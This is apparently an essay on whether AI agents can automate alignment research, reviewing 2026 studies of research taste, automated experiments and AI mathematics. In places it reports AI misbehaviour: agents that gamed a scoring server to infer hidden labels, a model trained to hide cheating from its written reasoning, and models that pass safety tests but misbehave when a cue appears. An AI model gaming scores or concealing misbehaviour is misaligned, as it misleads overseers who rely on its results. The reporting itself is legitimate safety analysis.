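Their method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model generates multiple-choice questions about a paper it hasn't seen and assigns each possible answer a probability. A second model, which is given the paper's central idea, picks the answers. An answer to which the first model gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, so surprising answers add more bits than expected ones. The first model eventually proposes an idea, and a third model checks whether it captures the paper's main object of study and how that object works.

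The total cost K puts a lower limit on the chance that the model would have found the idea without help:

probability of finding the idea ≥ 2^(−K)

Without a guide, the model would pick each answer at random, with the probability it had assigned to that answer. Its chance of making all the same choices would be the product of those probabilities, or 2^(−K), where K is the total number of bits. In an illustration by Wen and colleagues, three answers lead the model to a famous neural network design, and K is 7.38. The model would therefore find that design unaided at least once in about 167 attempts, on average.

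For real papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits, a median of 69.9, compared with 102.4 for GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights. At 69.9 bits, the chance of finding one particular idea is at least about 1 in 10²¹ per attempt, and it could be higher because the model could reach the same idea through other questions. Wen and colleagues point out that a model can have excellent ideas without being likely to have any specific one. They give no figure for human experts, so we can't tell whether 70 bits is good.

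The bit counts suggest that most of the difficulty lies in the idea itself rather than in the choice of topic or type of contribution. The questions begin with a fixed list of 3,035 topics and 11 types of contribution. If all of these were equally likely, choosing one of each would take about 15 bits (log₂ 3,035 ≈ 11.6 and log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5), leaving around 55 of Fable's 70 bits for the idea. So even a frontier model that knows the topic and the kind of paper is still far from the specific idea, although a human expert with the same information would be too.

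When Wen and colleagues picked at random among Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the median number of bits needed fell to 55.8, which raises the guaranteed chance of success about 18,000-fold. Choosing among three models adds at most 1.6 bits to what the best model for a given paper needs, so the drop means different models did best on different papers. Some of that may be luck, since a second run of the same model could also do better. But a developer worried about copies of a model having identical ideas should probably use several models.

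Wen and colleagues also compared GLM 5.3 with its predecessor and found that further training after pretraining could substantially reduce the cost. So later training doesn't always move models away from human ideas. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and those models had a guide to steer them.

### Predicting follow-up experiments in safety research

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026), a forum post, tested the ideas closest to an alignment researcher's daily work, which are the next experiments in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 split each of four recent safety papers into its main finding and the experiments that supported or extended it. Seven models were shown only the main finding and had up to 64 proposals to predict the missing experiments. Opus then judged which experiments they had recovered. A proposal counted only if it varied the same thing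 in the same way as the original experiment, whatever result it predicted.

The table gives the four-run average for the model that did best on each paper, and the number of experiments that at least one model found.

| Paper | Hidden experiments | Best model, 4 proposals | Best model, 64 proposals | All models, 64 proposals each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
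| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results with four proposals are more impressive than those with 64, which the post concentrates on, because a model limited to four has to decide which experiments matter most. On the first paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.2 hits out of a possible 4, which is good agreement with experienced researchers about next steps. However, picking the best of seven models inflates the figures, and on Model Spec Midtraining none of the Claude models averaged even one hit.

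More capable models weren't clearly better. With 64 proposals, Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers. The figures for Alignment Pretraining leave out Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 because both claimed to recognise the paper. A commenter pointed out that Haiku came out two months before the paper, and the person who replied conceded that the check for memorisation was poor. The commenter was more worried about the small number of papers and whether the prompts drew out the models' best performance.

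The tested models did worst on Conditional Misalignment, which trained other models on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. Those trained models behaved well in ordinary safety tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments then tested inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples while a prompt tells it to play an evil assistant. Models trained this way also pass the usual tests and misbehave when a cue appears. None of the tested models connected the fish result to inoculation prompting. After seeing one of the inoculation experiments, three models proposed the most similar one in about a quarter of runs, but none proposed the two that required the most further thought.

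The researchers had noticed that an established safety technique might have the same hidden flaw as their fish recipes, which is what colleagues usually mean by taste. But the prompt had asked for controls and extensions of the main finding, so it may have discouraged such leaps. The models' suggestions were sensible. GPT-5.5 proposed making the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous, to check whether the effect depended on fish. Sonnet proposed checking whether a tester who hadn't seen the data could find the cue in the trained model. Both proposals scored zero because they weren't in the paper, but we can't tell without running them whether they would have taught us less than the paper's experiments.

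## What models achieve when they carry research through

In 2026, several groups let AI agents run experiments, which is the surest way to learn whether an experiment was worth running. Their results come closer to an outcome test than anything in the previous sections. To interpret them, we need to know who chose the problem, who set the measure of success, what the model decided and who checked the result.

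### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the student to outperform its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

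PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's, and c is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 64.6%, the student has recovered 23% of the gap between w and c.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. If the researchers each worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours.

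People chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents came up with the methods, designed the experiments and shared their findings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers did.

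Anthropic picked this problem because it suits automation unusually well. A server scored every submission, and agents could submit as often as they liked. Some abused this by changing one answer at a time and using the score to infer the correct label. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Even without cheating, an agent could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data, so the 97% is probably a little too high.

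On new data, a stricter test, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers then tried a method in the production system that trains Claude models, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78%, so we can't tell from this failure how the best method would have done. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, and they say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. Judging whether a result will carry over to other settings is part of taste, and the agents had no reason to practise it because of how they were scored.

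In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents that picked each idea after seeing how the last one had scored, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The trials were informal, but they suggest that the agents were better at reacting to results than at predicting them.

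### Ten known safety failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical task of correcting ten faults in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. People chose the faults and the tests for each. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores before trying again.

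For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three tests scores 50%, while one that closes 80% on two and none on the third scores zero. A method also fails if it significantly damages the model's general abilities.

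For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the agents never saw. Methods selected with the help of that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. These results are better evidence of general usefulness than the April project's.

In a separate trial closer to production, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent was optimising for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

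Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The conditions strongly favoured the agents. They saw scores after every attempt, while the researchers submitted a plan and never learned its score. For three of the faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. Scores were combined with a geometric mean, so neglecting a single test could cause a zero, and a researcher who saw the scores might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard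 deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

In another of their experiments, more relevant to taste, they started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. So for these problems, an experienced researcher's choice of approach added nothing the agents couldn't find for themselves. But agents in both groups had read the same literature, and those with a human idea could drop it after a fair try.

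The agents' own choices were conventional. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published approach. Of those for power-seeking, 95% came from one standard family. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated novel, the agents' scores on the tests they were optimising stayed the same or improved. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

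### When volume can replace taste

Anthropic suggests that testing many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Suppose a good researcher has time to test five ideas, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If an agent tests 150 ideas, each with only a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%.

This assumes that the test is always right. Suppose it passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. On average, the agent has 3 good ideas and 147 bad ones, of which about 7 pass, so only 29% of its passing ideas are good. The researcher has 1 good idea and 4 bad ones, of which 0.2 pass, so 83% of her passing ideas are good. With an unreliable test, somebody with taste still has to sort through the agent's ideas that pass.

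An accurate score that is easy to obtain can therefore hide the agents' lack of taste. To find out whether they have taste, we need to see what they do without such a score.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used, two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model has learned from.

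The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at an approach, and each agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus credits for running experiments. The agents chose the hypotheses, data, experiments and conclusions. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

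The most damaging mistakes were poor judgements about what to do next. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

That agent also concluded from a few failed attempts that nothing inside the model could help detect the change in the data. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The researcher with the lie-detecting probes would make the same mistake if they tried six probes and concluded that a model's internal numbers contain no trace of lying.

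AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the examples were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seem to have given fatal objections about the same weight as minor ones, and they put too much trust in the one AI reviewer that liked their early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

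Other failures had less to do with taste. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and one agent never used a paid review it had been told to get. Both agents also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, a mistake that may have come from imitation. Kirgis and colleagues think it happened because models learn from human data but work at a very different speed, so they misjudge what they can do in an hour.

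The writing was poor too, even after the agents revised it for readability. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. We would expect an agent that had mastered the surface features of research papers to do better.

The reviewers judged only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. The original researchers had spent months on their own answers, and no human team attempted the questions in six days. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and the model found better data but made most of the same mistakes.

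The contrast with Chen and colleagues' study is still informative because both studies used Opus 4.8. When the model received a score every half hour, it could recover from a poor choice by trying again. Without these scores, it had to judge whether a failed test meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too small, and it judged badly.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system for research on walking robots in which AI agents do only mechanical work. A separate component stores the user's research taste and uses it to make every subjective judgement. The system reportedly revived an abandoned approach and disproved one of its own hypotheses, but a person had to supply the taste.

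### Open problems in mathematics

The view that models are competent but unoriginal is hardest to defend in mathematics, because an open problem has no published solution to copy and a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, selected them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. He considers a human solution to any of them worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean.

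GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member N can't get too small, which means that some constant c > 0 satisfies

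N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

for every such set. In the two examples, N/2ⁿ is 8/16 = 0.50 and 7/16 ≈ 0.44. Mathematicians had got it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as close to zero as you like if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

Erdős had expected the opposite, so Astra wasn't simply adopting the experts' opinion. It also contradicted what Erdős and two colleagues suspected about another problem, which it solved in all six attempts. On a first look, those six solutions contain three distinct arguments.

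The originality of the ideas is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Experts need time to tell which kind of solution they are looking at, and they hadn't yet fully digested Astra's proofs.

In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described such breakthroughs as real but still fairly uncommon. By 29 October, Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

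### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

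Mathematicians are still checking the work. In late November 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* reported that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

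Even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in its coverage of ten results that OpenAI announced in August.

Experts have also questioned the originality of OpenAI's earlier results. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to Scientific American, the model used an approach that two human mathematicians had developed. But the model apparently found a way to make that approach work on a problem that had been open for about 90 years.

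These results make it hard to argue that models can only repeat solutions people have already found. Models may still be solving new problems by recombining known ideas, but people also do a lot of good mathematics that way.

The manuscripts also don't fit the idea that models produce polished writing with little behind it. If the proofs hold up, this model is better at mathematics than at imitating how mathematicians write. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the solution to one of his favourite problems.

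### Solving problems and choosing them

The table shows how the work was divided in each project.

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who set the measure of success | What the model decided | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers | Methods and experiments, from a vague starting direction | An automatic scorer, then the researchers on new data |
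| Chen and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers, mostly using public tests | Training methods and data | Automatic scorers, a hidden test and simulated conversations |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors, by conference standards | Hypotheses, data, experiments and conclusions | The same authors |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Mostly Erdős, with Bloom selecting | Adamczewski and Bloom, who required a Lean proof | Whether to prove or disprove, and how | A Lean proof checker |
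| OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI, or possibly the model in some cases | OpenAI | The proofs | Lean for about 42% of main results, and mathematicians |

People chose the problem in every case, except possibly for some of OpenAI's manuscripts. Choosing a good problem takes a lot of judgement. Mathematicians have worked on many of Bloom's 68 conjectures for decades, so a model given one doesn't have to assess whether the answer would interest anyone.

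Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder in his own work to discover the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it. Astra must have some of this ability, because solving a hard conjecture also requires finding useful lemmas. But a lemma's usefulness could be checked by whether it helped complete the proof, and no such check exists for a whole new line of research.

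OpenAI's release might contain evidence about that harder choice. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked.

Even if the model posed the question itself, a correct answer wouldn't show that the question was fruitful. If OpenAI said which questions came from the model, mathematicians could check in a few years whether the answers had led to new methods or further results more often than answers to comparable questions from people. OpenAI would also have to publish the questions the model failed to answer, as Sutherland has asked. Otherwise, we would see only its successes.

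The Navier–Stokes result shows how hard it can be to establish who chose a direction. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said that its model had solved a related problem by totally different means. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach as well as the problem. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warns that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would leave models that imitate them with even less evidence of how people choose problems.

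### How much imitation contributed

All these models were trained both by imitation and on outcomes, so their successes provide little evidence about what imitation alone can achieve. As they worked, most of them also received feedback from a scorer or proof checker on whether an attempt had succeeded.

The agents probably learned many of their approaches by imitation. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly used methods that dominate the literature, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with hypotheses like the researchers' own, before any experiment could guide them. This is some evidence that models can reproduce a researcher's first choice of approach. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't do what a good researcher does after that choice fails.

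The mathematical results are harder to attribute to imitation. Proofs are well suited to outcome-based training because a computer can check millions of them, and OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the manuscripts. Comparing a base model with its finished version would help here too, provided both had the same proof checker and computing budget. If the base model solved a problem once in 400 attempts and the finished model once in 4, a model trained on human text could already find the necessary ideas, and later training made them a hundred times easier to find. If the base model never succeeded, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lacked the idea or only the ability to keep working on one proof for 15 hours.

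## How much taste alignment research needs

A model working on one of Erdős's conjectures can still succeed after many bad guesses, because a proof checker rejects them. No comparable program can show that an AI system is safe to release. The amount of taste needed by a model that imitates alignment researchers therefore depends on how people can check its work.

### Three ways of checking alignment research

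In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The researcher with the lie-detecting probes may well do all three.

Suppose a colleague gives a researcher 1,000 labelled statements and asks her to raise a probe's accuracy on them from 80% to 90%. Carlsmith calls this "number go up" work. In alignment, it includes lowering the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on tasks. The colleague has already chosen the problem and the measure of success, so the researcher needs taste mainly for choosing an approach and her next steps. AI agents can make up for poor choices here by trying many methods, as they did in Anthropic's automated-research studies.

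Better choices still reduce the number of attempts needed. Wen and colleagues consider a simple search program that receives only each method's score. If a method scores badly because its training became unstable, the program may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training logs could change a setting and run the method again.

Somebody also has to decide whether the score is worth raising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores only approximate how a model would behave in real use. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training with rewards, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental research, but he groups it with conceptual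 work when he considers what AI could automate. Research that has a score to raise needs little taste partly because someone with taste has already designed the score.

Now suppose the researcher wants to know why her probe fails when nobody has told the model to lie. She can't answer that with a single number. She has to judge whether each experiment was sound, how to interpret it and what to try next. Carlsmith calls this kind of work "normal science". One of his examples is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it, so anyone who trusted the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the training had stopped the cheating. If the researcher picks her own question, this work requires all four choices of taste, but it depends most on choosing good next steps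 and knowing which results to trust.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such experiments. Researchers can inspect a model's internals and rerun it quickly and as often as they like, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. A wrong interpretation will often predict something that another experiment can test. An imitator with mediocre taste would waste some experiments, but it would have a chance to discover its mistakes.

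Finally, suppose her company asks whether probes like hers would justify trusting a model far more capable than any that exists. Nobody can run the experiment before the company has to decide, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, which he defines by how people evaluate the work rather than by the skill it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include early proposals for AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, and attempts to define what an agent is.

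Conceptual work requires choosing good problems and approaches and recognizing which evidence bears on the question. Researchers must also choose next steps, but no result shows them when they have chosen badly. The work may also need new concepts, which a fixed copy of a researcher might be unable to form. People have a poor record at this kind of work, as the long disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Carlsmith adds that philosophers agree more about what counts as good work than about the answers. An imitator could therefore learn to write philosophy that experts admire without getting any closer to the truth.

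The amount of taste a question requires can fall over time. People could once only argue about whether models would deceive their trainers, but now they can test some versions of the idea. A developer in a hurry, though, may not be able to wait for a question to become testable.

Imitation would be most useful where people can't check the results. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on the work of a top researcher. If developers had good reason to trust it to act like that researcher even when they couldn't evaluate its answers, they would have a quick route to automating alignment research. He considers it a very open question whether this would work, but thinks experiments could help answer it. He also mentions that alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, which makes automation in general harder. The shortage is probably worst for conceptual work, where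 the imitator also has to learn to choose problems, a skill the written record covers least.

People also disagree about how much conceptual work the proposal needs. Carlsmith expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need a good deal of it. For the first system that can match top alignment researchers, he is cautiously optimistic that developers can rely mostly on experiments, just as people could build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics themselves. Developers could then use the automated experimenters to improve how people check harder work. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialisms could use the AI to reproduce them. But even the first system needs a safety argument, which somebody has to build from many different kinds of evidence.

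### The case that modest taste is enough

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, AI advances mostly because people make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this. People could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and leave the rest to the model. A model that imitates researchers then wouldn't need good taste, because people would supply it.

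How much this speeds research up depends on what people still have to do. Suppose that in an ordinary project a researcher spends a share d of her time choosing the direction and a share c checking results, and that AI does everything else s times as fast. Then

increase in output = 1 / (d + c + (1 − d − c)/s)

If setting direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does the rest instantly, her output rises at most 20-fold (1/0.05). If checking takes another 15% of her time, it rises at most 5-fold (1/0.20). If AI does the remaining work only ten times as fast, these limits fall to about 6.9-fold and 3.6-fold.

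In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

People may take longer to check an AI's work than their own because they didn't see it develop. If checking takes twice as long, the 5-fold limit falls to 1/0.35, or about 2.9. Wen and colleagues haven't found this a serious problem yet. They needed far less time to understand and verify their agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them, but they expect harder cases if developers train agents only on outcomes.

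They also argue that if we judge taste only by the final results of the directions a researcher picks, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. In their own problem, an elegant statistical method might do worse than a plain one, and running both shows which does better.

The argument from incremental progress is weaker for alignment than for AI development in general. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in revenue or chip production, whereas people have to evaluate alignment with their fallible judgement. A capabilities team can also make a system bigger and see what breaks, because it can recover from almost any failure, but this is a bad way to find out whether a system would try to seize power.

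As research becomes easier to execute, the choices left to humans also become more important. A person who directs five times as much work wastes five times as much when she picks a bad direction. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, therefore expects senior researchers with good taste to become much more valuable. He thinks the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and he doubts that AI will replace human judgement there within 18 months. Even *Alignment is not solved*, an optimistic post by an Anthropic alignment researcher, acknowledges that taste might become the bottleneck. It also reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas, which evidently doesn't test everything the team needs.

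If people supply the direction, then, they need enough taste of their own, and they need to recognise when the model has gone wrong.

### Directing work you can't judge

John Wentworth doubts that people could do this for alignment. He begins *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get the client to see why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks developers who hand alignment over to AI would be in the client's position, and that a cleverer expert wouldn't help them much.

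A client like this asks for the wrong thing. He also can't tell an expert from a confident fraud, so he may well hire the fraud. And because he doesn't notice when the work is bad, he can't improve it by trying again.

The hiring problem applies to imitation because a developer has to decide whose records to train on. Someone who can't recognise good alignment research will have to go by reputation or citations. Clymer's plan to sample researchers from every camp avoids this decision, but the agents would then copy both good and bad judgement. Somebody would still have to decide which agents to believe.

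In Wentworth's example of such a mistake, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. But the model has produced the kind of reassurance people write in that position without assessing the plan, so its answer is surface output even though it isn't a lie. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects the real ones to be subtler.

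The best answer to Wentworth is that checking an idea is usually easier than having it. People hire lawyers and engineers whose work they couldn't do, and they often get what they need. A review of his post adds that if this principle were mostly false, someone who had fully solved alignment couldn't convince the people who mattered. If people can't recognise a good solution, they can't safely accept one from a colleague either, so this inability would also undermine human alignment research.

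Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research rather than to please whoever reads it. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they need to examine the work itself more closely. A faithful imitator would reduce this difference, because it would have learned from people who were trying to do good research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give several reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research than in human research. One is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. This affects models trained with rewards much more than a pure imitator, which isn't trained to win approval. But an imitator could still make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test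 for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

How much easier it is to check research than to produce it depends on the kind of research. A computer can take minutes to check a proof that took years to find. In conceptual research, checking an argument takes hard thought, as producing one does. Experienced researchers agreed little more often than chance even about TASTE's proposals for experiments before they discussed them. So Wentworth's argument is weak for work that a good metric can score. It has some force for experiments that need interpretation, because a person who doesn't know what to doubt won't ask for the right control, and it is strongest for conceptual work.

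He thinks clients with somewhat better understanding should get somewhat better results, even if they aren't perfect, so he advises people who hope to outsource alignment to become better at alignment themselves. Anthropic's argument also relies on people with good judgement. The disagreement is over whether those people already know enough to direct the work.

### Ten choices in a row

A modest gap in taste can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how a project's choices fit together. Suppose an imitator makes the right research choice 60% of the time and an experienced researcher 77% of the time. These are the scores of the best model and of the researchers on TASTE, the test by Baig and colleagues. They are only assumptions here, because TASTE measures agreement about proposals rather than whether projects succeed.

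The first case is a set of independent projects, each with one important choice and a result that anyone can check. A researcher who runs 100 of them gets 77 successes. The imitator succeeds 60% of the time, so it needs 77/0.60, or about 128 projects, to match that. This is only 1.28 times as many, and a fast copy could run them easily. Its 51 failures use computing power but do no other harm.

If a project involves ten successive choices that must all be right, the imitator succeeds with probability 0.60¹⁰, or 0.6%, and the researcher with probability 0.77¹⁰, or 7.3%, a 12-fold gap. If people can at least check the final result, the imitator can still catch up by making 12 times as many attempts. If they can check each step before the next one begins, the imitator repeats only the steps it got wrong. It then needs an average of 16.7 attempts to complete ten steps, compared with the researcher's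 13.0, which brings the ratio back to 1.28.

Most projects fall between these cases, because researchers notice and correct some of their wrong choices. If the researcher corrects half of hers, her chance of getting each step right rises from 77% to 88.5%. The same ability would raise the imitator's chance from 60% to 80%.

| | Imitator | Researcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 60% | 77% | 1.28 |
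| Ten choices, with no mistakes corrected | 0.6% | 7.3% | 12 |
| Ten choices, when both correct half of their mistakes | 10.7% | 29.5% | 2.7 |
| Ten choices, when only the researcher does | 0.6% | 29.5% | 49 |

In this example, noticing mistakes matters more than making good initial choices. If the imitator corrected half of its mistakes and the researcher corrected none of hers, the imitator would do better. The ability to notice mistakes depends largely on knowing which results to trust, the choice that existing tests of models cover worst. The agents also lacked this ability when Kirgis and colleagues gave them research questions without a score.

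More attempts help only if somebody can recognise a success. In 165 ten-step projects, the imitator would on average get one completely right. If nobody could tell which one, a project picked at random would have only a 0.6% chance of being sound. An imperfect reviewer has the same problem as an unreliable automatic test. If she accepts every sound project but also 10% of the unsound ones, only about 6% of the imitator's projects that she accepts are sound.

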